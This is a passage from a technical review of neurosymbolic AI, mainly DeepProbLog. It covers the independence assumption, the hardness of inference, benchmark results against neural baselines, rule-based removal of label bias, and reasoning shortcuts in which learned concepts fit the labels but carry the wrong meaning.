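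The choice of query also matters. Suppose a network recognises the red and green lights of a traffic light separately and gives each a 0.5 probability of being on, and a rule defines a signal as valid if the two lights are not both on. The program correctly computes that the signal is valid with probability 0.75. This probability measures how far the network's outputs agree with the rule, but the rule doesn't by itself correct them.

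### The independence assumption

ProbLog treats its facts as independent, but its rules can create dependence between the conclusions. In the alarm program, Mary calls with probability 0.14 and John with probability 0.112. If their calls were independent, both would happen with probability about 0.016, but the program gives 0.056 because both calls depend on the same alarm. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) defends combining independent choices with a deterministic system as a general way to build probabilistic models, and traces the idea back to Laplace in 1814.

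The dispute is about independent choices whose probabilities come from a neural network. For a given input, a network with a separate output for each fact gives the probability of each one, but cannot represent that two facts go together or exclude each other. Treating the facts as independent keeps the computation manageable, since $n$ yes-or-no facts need only $n$ numbers instead of one for each of $2^n$ worlds.

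The traffic light comes from the main criticism of this assumption, by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. With independent outputs, the probability that the red and green lights are not both on is

$$P(\text{valid}) = 1 - p(\text{red}) \cdot p(\text{green})$$

Training pushes this towards 1, which it reaches only if one of the two probabilities is 0. The network therefore learns to predict with certainty that a particular light is off, although the rule gives no reason to prefer either. It cannot represent that one light is on but it is unknown which. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for every logical constraint, independent outputs satisfy the constraint fully only when they are certain about enough facts to make it true whatever the remaining facts are.

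They also prove that the best solutions are often disconnected from one another. For example, if two digits add up to 1, the network can satisfy the rule with certainty by reading them as 0 and 1 or as 1 and 0. Halfway between these readings, it gives each image a 0.5 probability of being 0 and a 0.5 probability of being 1, so the right sum has a probability of only 0.5. A network that starts training near the wrong reading therefore has to lower the probability of the right sum before it can reach the correct reading. This result applies to the space of output probabilities, and a real network's weights may offer other routes.

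Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that the critics left out half of the loss. The full loss also penalises the network for calling negative examples, which break the rule, valid. They tested this in DeepProbLog, using handwritten ones and zeros to represent lights that are on and off. Two separate networks, one per light, learned from 3,200 examples labelled only as valid or invalid, and showed no bias towards arbitrary certainty. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse. One of its three "valid" outputs came to dominate regardless of what the images showed, although the network could in principle express any distribution.

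The experiment shows that the bias need not appear when the data determine the answer. Each light had its own clear image, so the right answer was certain and the two lights were independent given the images. The experiment doesn't address images that leave the answer open. Negative examples also don't change the formula above, in which the loss for a valid input reaches its minimum only when one probability is 0. Van Krieken and colleagues are right about what independent outputs can express, but that limitation may do little harm on clean benchmark data. Their own simulation also found that more expressive outputs tended towards certainty, so using them does not ensure that a model will express uncertainty when it should.

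A programmer can sometimes avoid the problem within DeepProbLog. For example, a single neural predicate with the outcomes "red", "green" and "neither" could not produce the forbidden combination, and it could divide its probability among the three in any way. But the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of facts treated jointly.

### How hard the computation is

Computing a success probability exactly is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"), meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, and no known method is fast on all such problems. In DeepProbLog, the difficulty arises when formulas are compiled into circuits, because some formulas have only enormous circuits.

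Training needs gradients, and one might hope that these are easier. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that they are not. The derivative of a query's probability with respect to a fact $x$ is the difference between two probabilities of the same kind:

$$\frac{\partial P(q)}{\partial p_x} = P(q \mid x) - P(q \mid \neg x)$$

In the alarm example, Mary calls with probability 0.5 if there is an earthquake and 0.05 if there isn't. The difference, 0.45, is the derivative found earlier. A fast way to compute such derivatives would also be a fast way to compute the probabilities, so exact gradients are as hard to compute as exact inference.

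Maene and colleagues show that approximation is still NP-hard, even when a method only has to keep the relative error below a chosen limit with high probability. The obvious method is to draw random worlds and count how many satisfy the query. But if thirty facts each have a probability of one half and the query holds in only one of the possible worlds, a random draw finds that world about once in a billion tries. An untrained network produces this kind of even uncertainty.

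The sampled gradient does become reliable as the network grows more confident, because random draws then hit the right worlds more often. In the same paper's test on sums of four-digit numbers, this happened after about 700 training steps. For large problems, though, the network may have to classify nearly every fact correctly before sampling works, and it cannot get there without useful gradients. Labelling some of the digits directly helps, but not enough in the worst case.

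Maene and colleagues therefore propose an estimator, WeightME, that samples only from worlds in which the query holds. Under mild assumptions, it achieves the desired accuracy with few calls to a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make a logical formula true. Each call can be slow, since finding such values is an NP-complete problem.

Such results affect the guarantee as well as the running time. A common shortcut is to keep only the $k$ most probable explanations of a query. With $k = 1$, the only explanation left for Mary's call is the earthquake, so the answer drops from 0.14 to 0.10. The derivative for the burglary becomes 0, so training would learn nothing about burglaries from this example. The rules in the program are unchanged, but the system no longer computes the probability they imply. Later systems from Leuven run the exact computation much faster, so shortcuts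 become necessary only on larger problems.

### The 2025 definition

By the mid-2020s there were dozens of neurosymbolic systems with their own languages and mathematics. In an attempt to state what they have in common, De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, define neurosymbolic inference as the computation of

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_{\Omega'} l(\varphi, \omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi, \omega)\, dm(\omega)$$

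Here $\varphi$ is a logical sentence and $\omega$ is an interpretation, which assigns values to the symbols and is much like a possible world. The logic function $l$ selects the interpretations to include, and the belief function $b_\theta$ gives each a weight that usually depends on a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The measure $m$ specifies how to add up the results. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes the total as the expected belief that the formula holds in a possible world.

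DeepProbLog is a special case in which the logic function is 1 if the query is true in a world and 0 otherwise, and the belief function is the product of the facts' probabilities. With finitely many worlds, the integral becomes the sum that defines success probability. Systems with continuous quantities, such as DeepProbLog's successor DeepSeaProbLog, need the integral.

Other choices give fuzzy systems, in which a statement can be partly true. De Smet and De Raedt use the sentence "happiness requires a coffee or a publication". Suppose happiness has the value 1, and coffee and publication each have 0.5. In the fuzzy logic they use, the two 0.5s add up to 1, so the sentence is completely true. If the same numbers are probabilities of independent events, as in DeepProbLog, the sentence is true with probability 0.75. Switching from one logic to the other therefore changes what the outputs mean,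 even if the rules look identical.

De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that fit their definition and show in detail how seven of them do. Without the neural network, the definition covers the older field of statistical relational learning. It does not describe how a system learns or directly cover the search for the single most likely world. De Smet and De Raedt deliberately exclude looser combinations of networks and symbols, but their definition admits some systems whose "logic" is itself computed by a neural network. They concede that this reopens the question of what counts as symbolic.

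*DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) presents a software framework based on this definition. Users write a set of rules and choose a probabilistic or a fuzzy reading, and the software compiles either one into circuits that run on graphics processors alongside the neural network. This makes it easier to compare systems while holding everything else fixed.

The definition is less useful for assurance because it doesn't specify where in a system the integral is computed, which determines whether the rules bind the system's predictions. The semantic loss, one of the 26 systems, computes the same kind of integral as DeepProbLog, but only during training, where it uses logic as a penalty, so the finished network can still break the rules.

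## Benchmark experiments: accuracy, data needs and running time

The main test in the first DeepProbLog experiments was adding two digits shown in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In 2018 Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images. The network took both images as input and chose among the 19 possible sums. Both systems were trained with only the sums as labels. An extended version of their paper, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021, varied the amount of training data and added two-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of test sums that each system got right.

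| Numbers to add | Training examples | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| One digit | 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| One digit | 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |
| Two digits | 15,000 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| Two digits | 1,500 | 1.3 | 87.2 |
| Two digits | 150 | 0.8 | 72.7 |

The accuracy gap between DeepProbLog and the convolutional network is small with plenty of training data but grows very large when data is scarce. DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart, while the convolutional network has to learn what every pair of numbers adds up to. There are 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, so each pair appears only once or twice on average even in 15,000 examples. DeepProbLog is also unreliable with 300 examples, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs.

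DeepProbLog also handled longer numbers than it had trained on. In 2018 the researchers trained it on one-digit sums and tested it on three-digit numbers, which the convolutional network could not attempt because its input has a fixed size. In the journal version, a network trained on one-digit sums got 93.4 per cent of two-digit sums right with no further training. This is close to the 94.5 per cent expected from squaring its 97.2 per cent accuracy on one-digit sums, since a two-digit sum involves four images instead of two and all the errors come from reading the digits.

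### What the convolutional network was missing

DeepProbLog is given the rule of addition, while the convolutional network has to learn it from examples, so the comparison is lopsided. The results show that supplying the rule helps a great deal, but not that it has to be supplied as a logic program. The probability of a sum is a fixed calculation on two lists of ten probabilities, and a programmer could write it as an untrained last layer in ordinary neural network software. That network would compute the same numbers as DeepProbLog and should learn just as well from the same data. The 2018 paper also tested a stronger baseline, which applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately but still had no rule of addition. It did better than the first convolutional network and worse than DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog's advantage over a hand-written layer is generality, because the programmer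 writes a rule in a line or two and the solver works out the calculation.

The sorting experiment is a fairer comparison, against differentiable Forth, a system by Bošnjak and colleagues in which neural networks fill gaps in a program. Both systems received a bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and compares neighbouring numbers, and the network had to learn when to swap two of them. After training on lists of four numbers, differentiable Forth sorted 49.22 per cent of lists of eight correctly and 20.65 per cent of lists of 64, while DeepProbLog scored 100 per cent on both. With training lists of three, both systems were perfect, but DeepProbLog reached that accuracy in 14 seconds and differentiable Forth needed 160 seconds on a graphics processor. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute differentiable Forth's failure to the computational burden of long program runs, so the result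 reflects efficiency more than logic.

The test set had only 32 lists, and a perfect score on 32 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 9 per cent. Testing the network directly would be a better check, because it only compares two numbers at a time. If these are single digits, as in the paper's example, there are only 100 possible pairs to test. If the network gets every pair right, the program sorts every list of single digits correctly, whatever its length. The symbolic part therefore makes this system easier to verify, although the task is tiny.

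DeepProbLog and differentiable Forth were about equally accurate on word problems. Each problem was a short text with three numbers. The networks predicted the order of the numbers and the operations, and the program did the arithmetic. DeepProbLog got 96 to 97 per cent right in the 2018 paper and up to 96.5 per cent in the journal version, compared with 96 per cent for differentiable Forth.

### Faster circuits and cheaper proofs

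Exact inference is #P-hard, and the journal version reports how long each stage takes. For one-digit addition, grounding and compiling took 0.01 seconds per example, while running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, on which four of ten training runs failed, these stages took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The program saves time by storing circuits and reusing them. This helps more with one-digit addition, which has only 19 distinct queries, than with four-digit addition, which has 19,999 possible sums.

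One way to save time is to run the circuits faster. *KLay* (2024) describes a layout for circuits that lets a graphics processor carry out many additions and multiplications at once. DeepLog, the Leuven framework of 2025 and 2026, uses it. In the software paper of 2026, Manhaeve and colleagues reprint timings from *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, here converted to milliseconds per query:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
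|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.011 | 0.00056 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no figure | 196 | 54 |

DeepLog on a graphics processor is about 11,000 times faster than DeepProbLog for one-digit numbers and about 870 times faster for three-digit numbers. But DeepLog's running time rises 355-fold from three digits to four, and another increase like that would bring a five-digit query to about 19 seconds. Faster hardware therefore makes longer numbers feasible, but running time still limits their length. The timings cover the network and the circuit but not grounding and compiling.

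*DeepStochLog* (2021) reports running several orders of magnitude faster than systems based on possible worlds, because it assigns probabilities to choices made during a proof. ProbLog assigns them to facts about the world, so when explanations overlap, the solver must compile a formula before it can compute a probability. In a stochastic logic program, if two rules could prove that the alarm goes off, the prover picks one, say the earthquake rule with probability 0.7 and the burglary rule with 0.3. Proofs that make different choices exclude each other, so the system can simply add their probabilities. However, the 0.7 is no longer the chance of an earthquake, so the result is not the probability a user needs to reason about uncertain facts.

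*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by using a neural network to score every possible next step of a proof, given everything that remains to be proved. Jiao and colleagues show that learning these scores is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem in which the policy chooses proof steps and the reward is +1 for proving a true query and −1 for proving a false one.

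This equivalence allows them to use dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer. Dynamic programming works well for column addition because only the carry, 0 or 1, passes from one column to the next. The number of distinct subproblems therefore grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, whereas the number of ways to read the images grows tenfold with each extra image.

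Jiao and colleagues compared the systems on sums of numbers with up to 500 digits and stopped any training run that reached 24 hours. The table shows the percentage of correct sums, with training time in minutes in brackets. A-NeSI and EXAL are approximate methods. A-NeSI trains an extra network to predict the result of inference, and EXAL uses sampling.

| System | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits | 500 digits |
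|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLay | timed out | | | |
| DeepStochLog | 92.7 (141) | timed out | | |
| A-NeSI | 92.6 (70) | 75.9 (917) | timed out | |
| EXAL | 91.8 (32) | 73.3 (145) | timed out | |
| DeepProofLog, dynamic programming | 94.0 (25) | 80.8 (42) | 37.8 (106) | 6.0 (469) |
| DeepProofLog, sampled proofs | 93.5 (26) | 76.9 (50) | 0.0 (283) | 0.0 (865) |

KLay fails at four digits, while DeepLog takes 54 milliseconds per query. This discrepancy likely arises because DeepLog's timings exclude grounding and compiling.

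Each sum of 500-digit numbers involves 1,000 images, so 6 per cent accuracy means the network reads about 99.7 per cent of the digits correctly, if errors are independent. The zeros in the last row are a failure of the version that learns from sampled proofs. It is meant for problems too large for dynamic programming, but on long numbers it converged to a poor strategy. DeepProofLog's best results therefore depend on writing the problem with few subproblems, which is easy for addition but may not be for a medical guideline.

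### Approximation with a known error

Keeping only a query's most probable explanations also saves time. In *DPNL*, a paper from Grenoble, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) tested a version of DeepProbLog that finds these explanations with A* search, which explores the most promising options first. On two-digit numbers, training took 0.026 seconds per example, against 0.478 for exact DeepProbLog, and accuracy was 89.5 per cent, against 91.0. The A* version got 83.7 per cent of three-digit sums right, where exact DeepProbLog ran out of time, but it also ran out of time at four digits. Users of such a method choose how much to search but don't learn how far the answer is from the true probability.

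Their own method, DPNL, takes its name from DPLL, a 1962 search procedure for logical formulas. DPNL fixes one uncertain value at a time and checks whether the outcome is already settled. Suppose four images show the digits of 28 and 35, and the query is whether the two numbers add up to 63. If the program tries 8 and 4 as the last digits, the sum must end in 2, so it can discard all 100 readings of the other two images. DeepProbLog would build a formula for all the successful readings before computing the probability.

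DPNL can also stop early and still guarantee bounds on the exact answer. If readings with a total probability of 0.60 produce the sum and readings with a total of 0.35 do not, the exact answer lies between 0.60 and 0.65. Users can demand a narrower interval for important decisions, so DPNL keeps part of the assurance that other approximations lose.

Exact DPNL needed 0.030 seconds per two-digit example, one-sixteenth of DeepProbLog's time. On four-digit sums it took 6.1 seconds per example and reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, while a version with a time limit on each example took 0.27 seconds and reached 82.7 per cent. Only the time-limited version finished the eight-digit sums. Its accuracy there was 72.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points, barely ahead of the 70.2 per cent for A-NeSI, which was more than 50 times faster.

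Results differ between papers. On four-digit sums, A-NeSI scored 92.6 per cent in the Leuven and Siena experiments and at most 66 per cent in those of Valentin and colleagues in Grenoble. Valentin and colleagues explain that they gave every method a short training budget and that A-NeSI does much better with a longer one. They didn't test DeepProofLog, so these results don't show which of the two newest systems is better.

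### Bias in the data, written as rules

The noise experiment in the journal version of the DeepProbLog paper was an early sign that a logic program can describe faulty labels. When 80 per cent of the training sums were random, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 8.8 per cent and DeepProbLog's to 46.4 per cent. A DeepProbLog program with an extra rule stating that some labels are random reached 73.2 per cent and estimated the share of random labels at 80.3 per cent.

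Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, apply the idea to unfair labels. The team, from Leuven and Ghent, uses the example of loan records in which some good applicants from poor neighbourhoods were refused:

```
h(X) :: can_pay_loan(X).
0.21 :: neg_bias(X) :- poor_neighborhood(X).
gets_loan(X) :- can_pay_loan(X), \+neg_bias(X).
```

Here `h` is a neural network and `\+` means "not". Suppose the network gives an applicant from a poor neighbourhood a 0.9 probability of being able to repay, but the record shows a refusal. Either the applicant could repay and was refused because of bias (probability 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.189), or the applicant could not repay (probability 0.1). Training still lowers the network's estimate, but only about a quarter as strongly as it would without the rules. After training, the designer can remove the rules and use the network alone.

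Adriaensen and colleagues compared their method, which uses rules to remove bias, with three standard remedies: leaving out the sensitive attribute, changing some of the training labels, and adjusting the trained model's predictions until both groups receive favourable ones equally often. They also trained one network on the biased labels and one on the true labels, as the worst and best cases. On synthetic datasets of 10,000 records, their method came close to the best case in both accuracy and the gap between groups. The standard remedies narrowed the gap but lost accuracy. When the groups truly differed, these remedies removed that difference as well, whereas the rules removed only the bias.

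The gains were smaller on real data. One dataset contained exam results for 856 students and predictions from annotators whom earlier researchers had primed to underrate male students. The method was trained on the predictions and matched the actual results better than the standard remedies did, but not as well as a network trained on those results. The remedies appeared better when judged against the biased predictions, so testing on biased labels can make the wrong method look better. The label "mouth slightly open" in a set of celebrity photographs contains many errors. Training on cleaned labels raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 10 per cent, and the method achieved part of that gain.

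The rules require a number for the strength of the bias, and in the synthetic tests the method received the true value. Learning it together with the network doesn't work, because different combinations of bias and network fit the data equally well. Estimating one such probability to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence, requires 184 people from the affected group who deserved the favourable label and whose biased label is also known. Small errors in this number did little harm in the synthetic tests. In lending, the hardest part may be finding out whether refused applicants would have repaid. The rules are short enough for a bank employee to dispute the figure of 0.21, but Adriaensen and colleagues didn't test whether people understand them.

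### How far the advantages reach

The saving in labels is large when the competing method isn't given the rule, and smaller when it is. Valentin and colleagues tested this on 440 leaf images from 11 plant species. A network predicted each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree turned these into a species. DPNL classified 80.8 per cent of the test leaves correctly. REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that also used the tree but not its logic, scored 79.6 per cent in less time. The difference is between one and two of the 110 test leaves. Exact DeepProbLog scored only 43.3 per cent, probably because of the training set-up, since it computes the same probabilities as DPNL.

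Jiao and colleagues also compared DeepProofLog with RotatE, a strong, purely neural model, on completing knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "Anna is Tom's aunt". The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect. RotatE scored 0.968 and DeepProofLog 0.986 on family relations, and they scored 0.833 and 0.834 on relations between word meanings. DeepProofLog started from RotatE's output, so its rules added almost nothing to accuracy on the harder word-meaning task, though they did add a proof for each answer.

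Generalisation to longer inputs has held up better, at least for addition and sorting. The programmer supplies an algorithm that works for any length, and the network only repeats the same small task more often. Exact rule-following also holds wherever inference is exact or the system reports bounds.

All of these tasks are far from what current large neural models do. The digit reader in the 2018 experiments had 44,000 parameters, and the purely neural baseline for the Sudoku puzzles in the newest paper is a plain convolutional network that performs at chance. None of the experiments includes a large language or vision model. Such models now solve school problems with three numbers easily, and De Raedt grants that they write programs very well. A model that can already read digits and write the addition rule needs no training on sums, so the saving in labels matters most where no pretrained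 model can recognise the inputs. If a model also runs the program it writes, the arithmetic is exact and the system has a symbolic part of its own, but unlike DeepProbLog it does not calculate how uncertain the answer is.

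## Tests of whether learned concepts mean what their names say

Benchmarks such as digit addition score only the final answer, but people who want to understand a neurosymbolic system look at the intermediate steps. If a DeepProbLog program stops a car, its user can read the rule that applied and the concept values that triggered it, such as "red light: 0.9". Jiao and colleagues even write that logical inference on top of neural modules "has been shown to effectively guarantee" interpretability, along with accuracy and generalisation.

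Concepts can comply with the rules without meaning what their names say, so compliance alone doesn't make them easier for people to understand. The belief that it does is behind such statements, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023). The rules fix how the concepts combine into an answer, while the programmer chooses the names. Unless someone labels red lights in the training images, the network never learns what "red light" is supposed to mean. The rules and values explain an answer only if the concepts have their intended meaning.

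### A network that swaps 0 and 1

Suppose a program receives two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and has to compute their exclusive-or (XOR). The XOR is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. One neural network reads both images, and the training examples are labelled only with the XOR. Suppose the network has learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Digits in the images | True XOR | Digits the network reads | XOR of those digits |
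|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every label is right and every concept is wrong. Further training doesn't correct this. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the network gives to "1" for the two images, the program computes

$$P(\text{XOR} = 1) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $q$ with $1-q$ does not change the value, so the swapped network has the same loss as the correct one on any number of examples. A single image with its digit labelled would distinguish the two networks.

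*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a traffic example of the same problem, using the rule that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops the car whenever it should, but its explanation names a light that isn't there. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance with an extra rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road.

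### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato, Stefano Teso and Andrea Passerini in Trento and Antonio Vergari in Edinburgh found a way to count such shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network reads, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. A reading fits the training data if it leads to the right label for every combination of concepts that occurs there. One of these readings is the correct one, so

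$$\text{number of shortcuts} = \#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

In the XOR task, a network that processes both images together could map each of the four pairs of digits to any of the four, which gives $4^4 = 256$ possible mappings. To fit the XOR labels, it must map 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10. This leaves $2^4 = 16$ mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network processes each image separately, only four mappings are possible: the correct one, swapping 0 and 1, always 0, and always 1. The last two make every pair look the same and so can't fit the labels, which leaves the swap as the only shortcut.

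Adding ordinary digits in this way has no shortcuts if the training data include every digit paired with itself, because a network that reads 7 as another digit gets 7 + 7 wrong. DeepProbLog's best-known benchmark is therefore a task in which a network must read the digits correctly to get every sum right, and its good results there don't carry over to tasks like XOR. Even for addition, the guarantee is weaker when the network gets some sums wrong. According to a 2023 result by Wang and others, the error rate on digits in a two-image task may fall only as fast as the square root of the error rate on sums.

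The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect of the data with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 fixes the reading of 5 and the other digits follow. For the traffic rule, however, a network can still confuse pedestrians and red lights even with a complete dataset.

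A developer can count the shortcuts before training a model. The count soon becomes too large to do by hand, so a tool called countrss translates it into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead treats the task as a constraint problem, searches exhaustively for shortcuts and adds constraints until none remain. If the count is zero, any DeepProbLog model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts. The proof assumes unlimited data, inputs that fully determine the concepts, and a correct rule. These assumptions are easier to meet with digits than with street scenes.

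### Right labels, wrong concepts

The 2023 paper also measured how often models learn shortcuts in practice. The researchers trained models on digit addition and on the XOR of three binary digits, using data that contained every possible combination of digits, and kept only the models that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the network processed all the digits together, 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog models for addition and all of those for XOR had learned a shortcut. None of the models had learned one when the network processed each digit separately. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere changes the XOR of three digits, but not of two, so a model that makes this swap does not fit the three-digit data.

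Separate handling was not enough when the data left out some combinations. In the even-odd task, training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A sum such as 12 can come from either kind of pair, so a model can learn to label even digits as odd ones and odd digits as even ones. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Like the semantic loss, logic tensor networks add a training penalty based on logic, but they use fuzzy logic.

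| Task | System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even-odd sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even-odd sums | Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Sums of a few digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Products of the same pairs | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sums and products together | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

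The products are the most worrying line, because a perfect score on the labels gives no hint that most of the concepts are wrong.

The driving task uses real dashcam images, 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "road clear", and four actions such as "stop". The evidence here is less clear because the model was far from a perfect fit, with a label score of 71.4, so some of the wrong concepts may be ordinary learning failures. The human annotations were also poor for the concepts behind left turns. Still, for certain actions the network assigned the same combination of concepts to all the different situations in the training images, as expected from a shortcut.

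Good concepts can also get worse with further training. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog learned high-quality concepts on one task and lost them when trained on the next, because a shortcut fitted both tasks.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the driving task, this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the label score from 71.4 to 68.2. In the even-odd task, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Adding a penalty that pushes the network to use all ten digits about equally often raised it to 88.0, and also training a second network to redraw each image from the concepts raised it to 96.2. Neither addition helped without the labels. Redrawing stops a network from giving two digits the same name, but it can still swap their names.

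In the worst case, concept labels rule out every shortcut only if they cover every combination of concepts. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations, although many of these never occur on a road. Reading each object separately reduces the number, but the developer must first know which part of the image contains which object. The developer can instead label only a few examples of each concept and make the network classify new images by their similarity to these examples. This works if images of the same concept resemble each other enough to form clusters. In the overview's comparison table, both methods prevented all shortcuts on the synthetic benchmarks, but no remedy tested on the driving scenes did.

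Pretrained vision models could supply the labels more cheaply. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that these models already distinguish elementary concepts like colour and shape, but cite recent findings that the models misidentify some basic visual concepts, so the labels would contain errors.

Training on several tasks that share their concepts can also help. Learning sums and products together brought the concept score to 99.8 without any labels for the digits. However, the developer needs labels for the second task and has to choose it well. For the examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking whether the first digit is larger still leaves shortcuts. So does asking for the product, contrary to the overview, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 gets the sum and the product right in both examples. Combining tasks therefore doesn't replace the count. Developers can also add rules in some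 tasks, although the rule of addition is fixed. For example, a rule that red and green lights exclude each other helps to separate red lights from pedestrians, if pedestrians sometimes appear together with a green light.

If no remedy is practical, the model can at least indicate uncertainty about its concepts. In the XOR task with a 1 followed by a 0, the training labels support two readings equally well, "1, 0" and "0, 1". DeepProbLog's independent outputs can't divide the probability between just these two, a limitation that van Krieken and colleagues criticised. DeepProbLog models tend to be confident even in wrong concepts, so high confidence doesn't show that the concepts are correct.

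A method called bears trains five to ten networks, encourages them to learn different shortcuts and averages their outputs. The networks' outputs agree on green lights, which have only one workable interpretation, and differ on pedestrians and red lights. The newer method NeSyDM uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step and can represent dependencies between them. According to the overview, it matches or improves on bears. Both methods need more computation and don't correct the concepts, but they show which ones are uncertain. People can label those first, which takes fewer labels than choosing by DeepProbLog's confidence.

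### Models that learn their own rules

In all these systems a person writes the rules, whereas concept-based models also learn the step from concepts to answer. In the simplest design, one network predicts named concepts, usually after being trained with concept labels, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the answer. Many newer designs represent each concept by an embedding, a long list of numbers that holds more information than "true" or "false", so the reader no longer knows what information the final step uses.

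Giuseppe Marra of KU Leuven helped develop two models that address this. The Deep Concept Reasoner, introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), uses the embeddings only to compose a logical rule for each input, then applies that rule to the concepts' truth values. For one picture the rule might be that something round and red is an apple, and for another that something round, green and not fuzzy is an apple. The model calculates its answer from the rule, so the rule can't misrepresent how the model reached that answer. However, nobody can review the model's behaviour in advance, because the next picture may produce a new rule.

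The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), learns a fixed rulebook. In each rule, every concept must be true, must be false, or is irrelevant, so three concepts allow 27 different rules, of which the rulebook holds a few. A neural network called the selector gives each rule a probability based on the input. For example, one rule might classify an object as an apple if it is round and red, and another if it is round and not soft. If the picture shows a round, green, firm object, only the second rule holds. If the selector gives the two rules probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the answer "apple" therefore gets 0.7.

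A person can read the whole rulebook and prove things about it before anyone uses the model. If every rule for "drive" requires "pedestrian" to be false, the model can't choose "drive" when its pedestrian concept is true, whatever the selector does. But the proof covers only the model's "pedestrian" concept, which may not track actual pedestrians. The selector is an ordinary neural network, so a reader can't see why it picks one rule over another. If the rulebook includes a rule in which every concept is irrelevant, that rule is always true, and the selector could in principle decide the answer by itself, though a reader would be able to see that the rule is there.

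A model that also learns the rules can go wrong in new ways. The overview summarises a 2025 analysis led by Samuele Bortolotti in Trento, which calls these failures joint reasoning shortcuts. Suppose a model has to learn when the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The rule "the sum is odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits all the data, even with perfect concepts, but fails on the missing pairs. Concept labels therefore don't guarantee the right rules. An advantage of readable rules is that a person can easily spot the missing case here. But if the network had swapped "odd" and "even", the rule would look just as sensible, and the reader couldn't tell that the concepts were wrong.

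Language models may soon write many of these rules. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a text description of a constraint and a list of variables with their meanings, and asked them to write the constraint as a logical formula. The best models often came close to the experts' formulas. Errors in a formula that was valid in form could have little effect on the finished system's predictions, so accurate predictions can't confirm that the rules are right, just as they can't confirm that the concepts mean what their names say.

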